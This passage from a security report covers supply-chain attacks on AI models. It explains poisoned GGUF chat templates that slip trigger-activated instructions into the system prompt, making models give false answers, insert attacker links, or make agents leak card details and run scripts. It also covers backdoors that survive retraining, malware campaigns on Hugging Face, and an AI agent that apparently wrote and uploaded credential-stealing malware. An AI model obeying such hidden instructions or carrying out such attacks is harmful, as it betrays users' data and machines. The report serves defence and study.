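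- Otherwise: prompt = original prompt

The hidden instruction goes into the system part of the prompt, ahead of any instructions from the company running the model. Producers train models to give that part priority, so the attack depends on the model behaving as trained. Another study, *BadTemplate* (2026), used a template to insert a backdoor instruction into the system prompt.

In 2024, researchers found a flaw in the library llama-cpp-python that let a template escape its engine and run commands on the machine. The remedy was to confine the template more strictly. Confinement does not stop a template from adding a sentence to a prompt, because templates are designed to add text.

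Companies often filter the messages going into a model, but the filter usually sits between the application and the program that runs the model, and the template is applied after that. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, also found that Hugging Face's website displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository, which may hold several such files compressed to different degrees. A user could read a clean template on the page and download a file with a poisoned one.

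Fogel works for Pillar Security, which reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was a matter of how the site displays templates and not a vulnerability. LM Studio's developers, who make a popular program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

### How well poisoned templates work

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean template and the altered one, and with and without the trigger phrase. This let them separate the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the phrase.

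In one experiment, the models answered 500 factual questions under each of the four conditions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger, but 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. In the other two conditions, it stayed within about two percentage points of normal. The wrong answers were fluent and believable; for example, one model answered that Aldous Huxley wrote *1984*.

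In another experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include the attacker's web address in its reply. Models included it in about 90% of triggered replies when it was in plain view, 81% when it was in a comment that a web page would not display, and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it in the other three conditions.

Larger models generally followed the hidden instruction more consistently. Among the Llama models, accuracy on the triggered questions fell from 19.2% at 1 billion parameters to 0.2% at 70 billion, and the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed the same trend. Qwen3-4B was the most resistant, answering 67.6% of the questions correctly. All eighteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

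The researchers also ran three of the models on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), the programs that load a model and produce its replies. The results were similar on all four, as one would expect, because each engine carries out the template's instructions before the model receives any input.

The consequences were more serious with agents, which are programs that let a model operate tools. The researchers gave a poisoned model to Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was a pair of labels on the payment form. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials with a task that never reached the form. In a similar test, the phrase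 "make it production ready" caused the coding agent OpenHands to insert a link to the attacker's script into a web page. These demonstrations were small and used invented data, but they required no change to the agent software.

Fogel and colleagues then tested the attack in 3,868 runs across two standard sets of agent tasks. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B, compared with under 1% without the trigger. On Agent Security Bench, Mistral-8B used the attacker's tool in 83% of triggered runs. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 34%, but it also chose that tool in 17% of runs with a clean template.

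Most of the defences tested made little difference because they were meant to stop hostile instructions in emails, web pages and tool descriptions, while the template's instruction arrives in the system message. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

A poisoned template is at least readable. The researchers released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with the producer's version. Companies and repackagers often have good reasons to change a template, so a difference calls for a closer look but does not prove an attack.

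Splunk found no poisoned templates when it examined GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that there were real cases by November, including the Mir2k campaign. ATLAS has an entry for altered templates.

### The part of a GGUF file that nothing reads

GGUF files can also carry data that has nothing to do with the model. The format's specification, in Debian's *gguf.md*, sets out the parts in this order:

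| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters GGUF, the format version, and the number of tensors (arrays of weights) and metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named settings, including the architecture, the tokenizer and usually the chat template |
| Tensor table | Each tensor's name, shape, number type and starting position |
| Padding | Zeros that bring the next part to a round position, by default a multiple of 32 bytes |
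| Tensor data | The weights |

To load a tensor, a program goes to the tensor's starting position and reads as many bytes as its shape and number type require. Suppose a file has one tensor of 64 by 64 numbers, at two bytes each, and the tensor's data begins at byte 4,096. The tensor takes up 8,192 bytes and ends at byte 12,288. If the file is 20,000 bytes long, the program does not need to read the last 7,712. The header does not give the file's total length, so the extra bytes do not contradict it.

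An attacker can append a whole program to a GGUF file, and the model will still load and answer as before. The safetensors loader's length checks, described earlier, prevent this in safetensors files. The appended program cannot start until something else extracts and runs it, such as a command that a poisoned template leads the user to paste.

### Do backdoors survive later changes?

People often fine-tune, merge or compress a model after downloading it. Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor in the model's weights, but not one in its architecture. Ring and Divyanshu (2025) compared the two kinds of backdoor for HiddenLayer in *Persistent Backdoors*. They made two versions of a small network that detects people in pictures, each with a backdoor that made it miss people when a red square was present. They planted one backdoor by fine-tuning on mislabelled pictures and the other by adding operations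 to the model's graph, then fine-tuned both versions on clean data.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Backdoor success with the red square |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Backdoor in the weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| The same, after clean fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |
| Backdoor in the graph | 76.8% | 100% |
| The same, after clean fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |

Fine-tuning left the backdoor in the weights with no measurable effect, since the clean model gave the same wrong answer about as often. Ring and Divyanshu say only that fine-tuning more than halved the backdoor's success. But the network was tiny, and the backdoor was crude enough to lower ordinary accuracy by nine points. HiddenLayer also sells a scanner for graph backdoors, so it has an interest in the comparison.

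Independent studies have also found that a backdoor in a model's architecture can survive retraining. Bober-Irizar and colleagues discarded all of a backdoored network's weights and retrained it from scratch on different images, and the checkerboard trigger still worked. Childress and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which an architectural backdoor had a 96.2% success rate after retraining, while the rate for a backdoor in the weights fell below 2%.

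Backdoors in language models can last longer than the one in HiddenLayer's small network. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then kept training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training. They call earlier findings on whether backdoors survive safety training inconclusive. An attacker who expects further training can also design the backdoor to withstand it.

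Merging dilutes an attacker's changes to the weights. For example, averaging the model equally with its clean parent halves each change. The backdoor may still work afterwards, and nobody can tell without testing the merged model. Averaging does not change a poisoned template, which will work in the merged model if the person merging copies it across.

Compressing a model does not reliably remove harmful behaviour. Quantization, which rounds the weights, is designed to preserve the model's behaviour and does not distinguish wanted behaviour from unwanted. It also leaves templates unchanged because they are text, and many of the models in the template experiments were already compressed to 4 or 8 bits. Ring and Divyanshu also converted their backdoored graph from PyTorch to ONNX and then to a format for Nvidia chips, and the backdoor still worked after each conversion.

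A poisoned template in a GGUF file may spread less than poisoned weights. People mostly use GGUF files to run models and fine-tune from the original weights, so the fine-tuned models would not inherit the poisoned template.

### Why a clean test result says so little

Ordinary tests can catch some tampering. They will reveal a false fact if they include a question about it, and they may show that a crude backdoor has made the model worse at its normal tasks. They cannot show how the model will respond to a trigger that the tester never tried.

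If a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary requests, a tester who tries 3,000 random requests has a 99.7% chance of never encountering it. Testing every possible phrase is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion three-word phrases, which would take about 32 years to test at a thousand per second.

Testing phrases close to the trigger may not help either. When Souly and colleagues tried such phrases, their models mostly behaved normally, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would probably have seen nothing wrong. A near miss reveals even less with a poisoned template, because without the trigger the model receives exactly the same prompt as it would from the clean template.

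The attacker faces a trade-off in choosing a trigger. A rare trigger is hard to find, but ordinary users may never type it, so the attacker needs a way to deliver it, perhaps in a picture or document the model will read. Many users will type a common phrase such as "please answer precisely", but realistic testing might also find it. It therefore makes sense to test a model with the wording and tasks its users will bring, including complete tasks such as paying for something, though this will not find a rare trigger.

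Researchers have also tried to find triggers by searching for an input that forces a suspicious output, or by looking for unusual activity inside the network. Childress and colleagues say these methods can be partly effective against backdoors in the weights but mostly fail against architectural ones. They also cite a theoretical result from 2022 showing that an attacker can build some backdoors that no practical test could distinguish from clean weights, even with full access to the model. This rules out a general test that could show that any given model is free of backdoors, though not every real backdoor is necessarily so well hidden.

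Models that write out their reasoning may reveal an attack while it is happening. Fogel and colleagues report that in every successful AgentDojo attack on Qwen3-8B, the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction before the model followed it. Someone reading it could have noticed, but many programs hide the reasoning, and an agent may act before anyone has read it.

Testers also need to use the same file, template and engine that will run in practice. Fogel notes that some engines supply their own template for common models and ignore the one in the file. A laboratory using such an engine could pass a model with a poisoned template, which would then run for a customer whose engine uses the template in the file.

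## How do malicious models reach users, and what have real attacks done?

A malicious model can do harm only after someone loads it. An attacker can publish it under a new name and try to attract users, or take over a name that people and programs already rely on. The real attacks described below all seem to have come from accounts the attackers opened themselves. Researchers have shown that taking over a trusted name also works, and doing so would give an attacker that name's existing users from the start.

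### Imitating a known model

In May 2026, the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter topped Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but thinks both were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The ranking was therefore not good evidence that other people had tried the model.

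The copied model card matched OpenAI's except for instructions to download the repository and run a script, so the victim had to start the attack by hand. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore change the malware by editing that text, without touching the repository. On Windows, the command led to a program that collected saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error.

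HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which had removed it by the next day. But the attacker had probably been active for at least two weeks, because on 24 April another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script, one of them under the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In the autumn, Pluto Security uncovered a campaign that used fake versions of Qwen2, an older Alibaba model. Alexander Antipov of the Russian news site SecurityLab describes it in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026). From September, somebody used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories posing as small Qwen2 models for testing. The campaign targeted people who run models on GPU servers using the programs Xinference and GPUStack. The hostile code ran only if the victim loaded the model with trust_remote_code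 switched on, and it ran before any weights loaded.

The most downloaded repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also deleted rival miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine through which the attacker can send it commands.

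Pluto Security found the first batch because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later added a version that could break out of a container (an isolated environment in which servers often run programs) and take over the whole machine. By 31 October, when Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy was still available under another account.

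By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. The number of infected servers is unknown but probably much lower, because developers often use tiny models in automatic tests, which may download the same model many times. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or some 16 cents per download, so most downloads probably led to little mining. The researchers did see nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

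*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another attack from earlier in the year that used Qwen2 as a disguise. The repository stayed online for three days in March and had 108 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Its only payload was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. Checking the file size would have shown that something was wrong, because a file that small can hold only about 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each, and the smallest real Qwen2 model has about half a billion parameters.

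### Malicious models that look like tests

Some attackers upload working malware without trying hard to attract users. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two such models on Hugging Face and named the technique behind them nullifAI. One model, uploaded by an account called who-r-u0000, had a long string of zeros for a name. Neither imitated a well-known model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept than an attempt to reach many people.

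The attackers had compressed both models in a format that PyTorch's ordinary loading command cannot open, so a victim would have had to unpack the file and load the pickle inside it separately. The pickle opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address, then failed with an error. The user would have seen a model that failed to load, but by then the attacker would already have had access to the machine.

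Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. It also changed the scanner to recognise threats in broken pickle files. ReversingLabs (2025) announced the discovery on 6 February.

Hugging Face does not always remove a model as soon as its scanner flags it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository called test-lora-weights that ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers when PyTorch loaded it in a controlled test. On 5 May 2026, Hugging Face was warning users that the model was unsafe but still let them download it.

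On 24 November 2026, the software company JFrog found a credential-stealing model that an AI agent had apparently written, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) gives this sequence from JFrog's report:

1. A new account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which posed as a version of Meta's Llama but contained a program for stealing credentials.
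2. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the machine that had made it. It copied that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them.
3. The account published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a library loads tokenizers.
4. About five hours after the first model, the same account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. This had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it.
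5. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day.

The leaked secrets included a database password, a list of tasks and a key for using OpenAI's models. JFrog concluded from these with high confidence that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

Users became victims only if they loaded one of the models with trust_remote_code on. The first model also had malicious pickle files and a chat template designed to break out of the template engine. Current versions of PyTorch block these pickles by default, and Transformers confines the template, but some other programs for running models lack these protections.

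The stolen data would have gone into the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A company whose servers fetch models from Hugging Face has to allow connections to the site, so it might not notice data being uploaded there. The second model looked for files and settings that suggest a particular company's system for running models. JFrog found no sign that data from a real victim had arrived.

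### Taking over an abandoned name

An attacker who can get a model's original name doesn't need to fool anyone with a misspelling. Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, showed how in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. Whoever registers it can publish a model under the same name as the old one, and programs that load the old model by name will get the new one.

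They illustrate the problem with a fictional company, DentalAI, which publishes a model called toothfAIry for finding cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, any program that requests DentalAI/toothfAIry gets an error. The developers may notice and choose another model. If they do nothing, and an attacker then registers the name and uploads a replacement, the program will start working again with the attacker's model.

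A change of ownership is harder to notice. Suppose another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so existing programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update them. If an attacker then registers the DentalAI name and creates a model with the same name as the original, the redirect stops working and the programs download the attacker's model without any error or interruption.

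Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. They searched Google's Vertex AI for models whose original account no longer existed, registered one of the account names, and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. Vertex AI still listed the model as one Google had verified for use. When the service deployed it, the researchers gained access to the container running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they got the permissions of the endpoint, the part of the customer's cloud account that ran the model.

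These were research demonstrations, and Saraf and Balassiano removed the hostile code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, including several well-known ones, that referred to models whose names someone could claim. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, offered some models with the same problem. A customer of any of these services could have received an impostor's model without visiting Hugging Face.

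Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them through Vertex AI. This doesn't protect programs that download the models directly from Hugging Face. When Saraf and Balassiano published their findings in September 2025, they wrote that the risk still existed.

Pinning a revision stops this attack, because the program gets an error if the attacker's repository does not contain the pinned version. Keeping a private copy of the model also works, if it was copied from the original.

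### Using stolen credentials

An attacker who steals a producer's login can use the account while the producer is still active. Hugging Face issues access tokens, strings of characters that let a program act on behalf of an account. With a stolen token that allows uploads, an attacker could replace a popular model's files without changing its name, download count or model card.

Malicious models can also collect such credentials. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter stole browser cookies, which HiddenLayer warns can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step. The model discovered by JFrog copied environment variables, where servers often keep their tokens. An attacker who infects one developer's computer could therefore gain access to a model that thousands of other people use.

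A break-in at the hub could expose many users' credentials at once. BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets* describes an earlier intrusion that compromised secrets belonging to the hub's Spaces. Hugging Face cancelled the affected tokens and told their owners. It also advised all users to switch to tokens with narrower permissions, which limit what a thief can do with a stolen token.

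AI agents carried out another intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, did not identify the model behind them, but OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). The intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and checked that its published software packages were clean. It was still working out whether the intrusion had reached partners' or customers' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

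Hugging Face later reported that it had found no unauthorised changes or packages distributed through its software supply chain. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the intruder may still have been able to make such changes. The findings are still reassuring for people who downloaded models that month, because the intruder does not seem to have used any such ability on them.

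### Changing a model after upload

A repository's owner can also publish a clean model, wait for people to download or check it, and then change it. An account called Mir2k did something similar with two models in November 2026. Their GGUF files had a Windows program hidden at the end from the start, but their chat templates were clean for the first few days.

Both were "uncensored" models, meaning someone had removed their safety training. This is effective bait because the original producers rarely offer such versions, so people who want one have to get it from a stranger. Stokel-Walker also reported thousands of genuine uncensored models on Hugging Face, so two more looked ordinary.

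A second account, timdedid, published poisoned models in the same week and also advertised them as uncensored. Düzgün found both sets in a scan of the whole hub. The dates below also draw on ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) and Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026).

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21–22 | timdedid published three identical models with poisoned templates. |
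| 22 | Mir2k created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people expected other producers to release. |
| 22–24 | Mir2k uploaded its two models, with the hidden program but clean templates. |
| 26 | Mir2k replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. Düzgün scanned the hub. |
| 27 | Düzgün published the findings. All five models were still online, with 2,428 downloads between them. |
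| 28 | Hugging Face had disabled all five. The count had reached 2,807. |

Mir2k's new template added an instruction, in French, for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows tool for running typed commands. If the user copied the command into PowerShell, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and started it. The first version of the command searched only one folder, and its replacement searched all of the user's folders, so the attacker was apparently still improving the method when Düzgün found it.

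The hidden program, called ollie, is a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the machine from elsewhere. It could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. The attack worked only if the user ran the command. Many people would be suspicious of a chatbot that began every answer with the same line of code, but someone asking for help with a computer problem might have thought it was part of the answer.

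Mir2k's models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November, but because of the delay, people who downloaded them before the 26th got the hidden program without the template that would lead them to run it. The delay also helped the attacker, because anyone who read the template in the first few days would have found nothing wrong. Pinning a revision from those days would have kept out the poisoned template, but the trojan would still have been in the file. Düzgün knew of no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program at the end of a model file with a template switched on later.

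The timdedid models were aimed at people who connect a model to an agent. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. In an ordinary chat program, the model could not have done this, but an agent with permission to use PowerShell could have, without the user copying anything. The trigger is so common that most users would have typed it within a few messages.

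Düzgün could not recover the script's next stage, so the attacker's goal is unclear. The three models had 482 downloads by 27 November. As with Mir2k, nobody knows how many people ran the attacker's code, and one person may account for several downloads.

Hugging Face acted within about a day of Düzgün's report, but it could not recall files that people already had. On 28 November, Faisal found that Ollama's public library still had a copy of one timdedid model with the poisoned template.

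## How many public models are malicious or unsafe, and who uses them?

Published counts of malicious or unsafe models on Hugging Face range from five to 51,700, mostly because the researchers were looking for different things. The highest count comes from *4M Models Scanned* by Protect AI, a security company whose scanner checks models for Hugging Face. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 malicious models in 2024, and *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) found 14. The lowest count comes from Düzgün's Malspark scan in November 2026, which uncovered the Mir2k and timdedid models.

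| Count | What they searched | What counted as a hit | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024: about 100 | New uploads, mainly PyTorch and Keras files | A real payload | Attacks in other formats or in Python files |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024: 14 | 12,973 models, loaded in an isolated container | Suspicious activity during loading that a person then judged malicious | Code that waits, or that runs only when someone uses the model |
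| Protect AI, April 2025: 51,700 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | Any sign that a model could run code, whatever its purpose, and some altered architectures | Backdoors in the weights |
| Protect AI's database, January 2026: 16,977 | Public models on Hugging Face | A flag for unsafe loading, unsafe operation or an altered architecture | Backdoors in the weights |
| Düzgün, November 2026: 5 | 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 had GGUF files | A harmful chat template or hidden program in a GGUF file | Attacks in all other formats, and models already deleted |

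### Models that attack their users

JFrog wrote that it counted only real, harmful payloads, but it also wrote that most "malicious" payloads on the hub came from researchers and bug hunters showing that they could run code. One of these only opened the calculator on a Mac. The number of genuine attacks was therefore probably much smaller than 100. The count is also more than two years old.

Intent is often hard to judge. One model in JFrog's count, baller423/goober2, opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. Another had the same payload with a different address, and its page carried a warning not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine with fake secrets to the attacker's server, but received no commands before the connection closed a day later. This suggests that the uploaders were researchers. However, users reported a third model, from the same account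 as the second, as dangerous, and JFrog took those users to be victims.

Casey and colleagues recorded what each model did while it loaded. Their program flagged 86 files for activity such as opening a network connection or starting another program. Of these, 72 only opened and closed a connection to the machine they were running on. Nine of the remaining 14 opened a reverse shell, three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed "pwnd!". Only the nine that opened a reverse shell, about one model in 1,400, were clearly dangerous.

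Casey and colleagues examined a random sample of 383 models by hand to check for attacks that the program had missed, and found none. The sample was too small to rule out such attacks. If the set had contained another 100 malicious models, a random sample of that size would have included none of them about one time in twenty.

Düzgün's scan covered far more models, but checked for fewer kinds of problems. Its tool, gguf-radar, reads a GGUF file's chat template and checks for data that does not belong to the model, without running anything. It found five hits among 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, or about one in 45,000. Splunk had found no poisoned templates in January, so attackers may only recently have started using them on the hub.

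The five malicious models came from a search of GGUF files, so they are only part of the total on Hugging Face. The search could not find attacks in pickle or Python files, and the fake Qwen2 campaign alone had published 31 repositories since September. The search also could not find models that Hugging Face had already removed, such as those JFrog reported two days before the scan. Nobody has published a count that covers every format and every kind of attack.

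### Models that could attack their users

Protect AI's numbers are much higher because its scanner counts models that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, regardless of intent. The company reasons that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This is a sensible policy for deciding what to inspect, but the resulting count is a poor measure of how many people are attacking the hub.

The count also depends on what the scanner can detect. In an earlier search of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354, or about 0.8%, that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. By April 2025, Protect AI had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, about 3.7% of the number of repositories it had scanned. The company had added file formats and four new kinds of check to its scanner in the previous six months, so the increase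 does not necessarily mean that uploaders had become more careless.

Protect AI publishes its results in a database called Insights DB, which researchers use as a list of risky models. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains that the database labels each model safe, suspicious or unsafe, and that people can dispute a finding. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 flagged models from the database in January 2026. The drop from 51,700 may only mean their list left out models labeled suspicious. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories at the end of February, so the models on the list made up about 0.6% of the hub.

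Many of these models are unsafe in format only, like the sentiment classifier described earlier. Two groups have checked models that Hugging Face's own pickle scanner labels unsafe, a different list but a similar kind of flag. JFrog (2025), which sells a competing scanner, reported that more than 96% of these flags were false alarms. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, inspected the 21 "unsafe" files they found among recent popular models, and all were harmless.

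### How much the hub still depends on pickle

Qin and colleagues also have the newest figures on pickle. They examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers of these models included Nvidia, IBM and OpenAI. OpenAI's most popular pickle model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

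A file's extension does not always show whether it contains pickle, so the researchers did not rely on file names alone. They started with 10,125 files that might contain pickle and accepted 8,859 as pickle because Hugging Face's scanner had results for them. They tested the rest, for example by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container, and found 685 more pickle files. They inspected those 685 by hand and found nothing malicious.

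The 9.3% is much lower than the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025, but they included popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new ones. Producers of new models seem to have largely moved away from pickle, but many older models still use it. The share among all popular models today is probably somewhere between the two figures.

Monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Much of this increase reflects the hub's growth. Over roughly the same period, the number of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads rose from 2,296 to 16,661 in Kellas and colleagues' data. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories still offered their models only in pickle.

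In March 2024, Casey and colleagues classed 59% of the model files in 4,023 leading repositories as unsafe. That figure includes ONNX files and NumPy arrays, which are less worrying than pickle files. Without those two formats, the share falls to 40%.

Casey and colleagues also reported that they could exploit 96% of the unsafe files they tried, meaning that they could add their own code to a copy of the model and get it to run. The result does not mean that the published models contained hostile code. For ONNX files, the victim would also have to run the added text as a separate step.

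### Where flagged models turn up

A risky model matters more if other people build on it. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for exact matches to the 16,977 names from Protect AI's database, and recorded any software packages that the matching repositories published. On Hugging Face, they searched the code of Spaces and found derived models through the tags that name a parent model.

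| Where they looked | Flagged models they found | What used them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 code repositories, with 21,313 mentions |
| Packages published from that code | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Derived models on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Two models could account for up to 16% of the 5,040 code repositories. One is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. It has the most mentions of any model and appears in 350 repositories. The other is the sentiment classifier, which appears in 449.

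Derived models do not always inherit the problem. Someone who fine-tunes a pickle model can save the result in safetensors, and only 43 of the 419 derived models were flagged. That number may be too low, because many derived models have no scan results. Of the 24 models derived from the sentiment classifier, only four had switched to safetensors. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Most of the risky files therefore seem to have been created when someone saved the new model.

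An exact match shows only that a public file contains a model's name. The name could be in a program that regularly loads the model, or in a comment, a table of test results or a list of models to avoid. The match also doesn't show which version of the model a program would get, or whether it would load the risky file or a safetensors copy next to it.

The search also missed some real uses. It could not cover private code, where most companies' products are, or find programs that assemble the model's name as they run or use a renamed copy of the model. Nguyen and colleagues call their figures an approximation of potential exposure. The 5,040 figure overstates how many public projects run a risky model and excludes private ones.

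When Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that were not tests, 1,156 files in 817 code repositories remained. This smaller number is more useful because the files were much more likely to be programs that actually use the models, although the filtering also removed such programs in other languages.

### What the code does with a flagged model

Nguyen and colleagues used those 1,156 files to study how developers load flagged models. They replaced every flagged name with the same marker and converted each program into a graph. The points in the graph represented parts of the program, such as values, function calls and conditions, and the links showed how they affected one another. For each library, an algorithm then searched for the 50 most common small graphs containing the marker.

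This produced 809 patterns, or 195 after the researchers removed any that were part of a larger one. They sorted these into four groups by how the name reached the function that downloads or loads the model:

- The program passes the name straight to the function.
- It stores the name in a variable first.
- It passes the name through another function that the developer wrote.
- It uses the name only if some condition is true.

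The conditions in the last group concerned practical matters, such as which model to use or whether a copy was already on the disk, rather than safety. None of the patterns checked a model's hash (a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file does) or verified who had made the model.

Some developers may still check where their models come from. The algorithm looks for common patterns, so it would miss a check that only a few projects make. A company might also inspect models before its programs can reach them, which would leave no trace in the code. But if developers routinely made such checks, some sign of it should have appeared in 817 code repositories.

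The researchers also checked whether the programs loaded flagged models in a way that could trigger the reported problem. They found 554 relevant places in the code and judged 553 vulnerable. In 272 cases, the program used a loading function that they describe as having no safeguard against malicious pickles. In another 261, a safeguard existed but the developer had turned it off or not specified it. The remaining 20 involved Keras and TensorFlow.

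The count of 553 programs is probably too high, because current versions of PyTorch, Keras and Transformers often turn safeguards on by default, even when a program doesn't mention them. Many of these programs would be vulnerable only with old versions of the libraries, and the study does not separate them from programs whose developers deliberately turned the protection off. The 48 places where developers switched on trust_remote_code are clearer evidence of risk, because they had to choose that setting.

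### Why downloads are not victims

News reports often use download counts to show how far a malicious model has spread. Düzgün writes in a headline that the five GGUF models "Reached 2400+ Victims", but warns in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for particular files. For most models, the file is config.json, so a program that fetches only the settings adds one download. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, even a HEAD request (a request for information about a file without the file itself) counts. Every GGUF file in a repository counts separately, so one person who copies a repository with eight GGUF files of the same model, each compressed differently, adds eight downloads.

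Hugging Face also counts repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. A project that fetches a model from scratch for each of 50 automatic tests a day would add about 1,500 downloads a month, even if nobody used the model for anything else. Attackers can add downloads too, as they probably did for the fake Privacy Filter. Lifetime totals can even fall, as users discussed in the 2026 forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

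A download count can also understate how many people use a model. Some companies keep their own copy of a model for all their staff, so a single download from Hugging Face may reach hundreds of people. Hugging Face's count also excludes downloads of copies on other sites, such as the timdedid model in Ollama's library.

Likes are a poor substitute because few people leave them. Wu and colleagues looked at 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and large enough to hold a real model, and only 66,909 had two or more likes. Among those, likes and downloads were only moderately related.

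Hugging Face has better data. Organisations on its most expensive plan can buy logs of requests for their own models, with coded user names and internet addresses that would let them estimate the number of separate users. But the publisher of a malicious model is the attacker, so only Hugging Face could make that estimate for the public.

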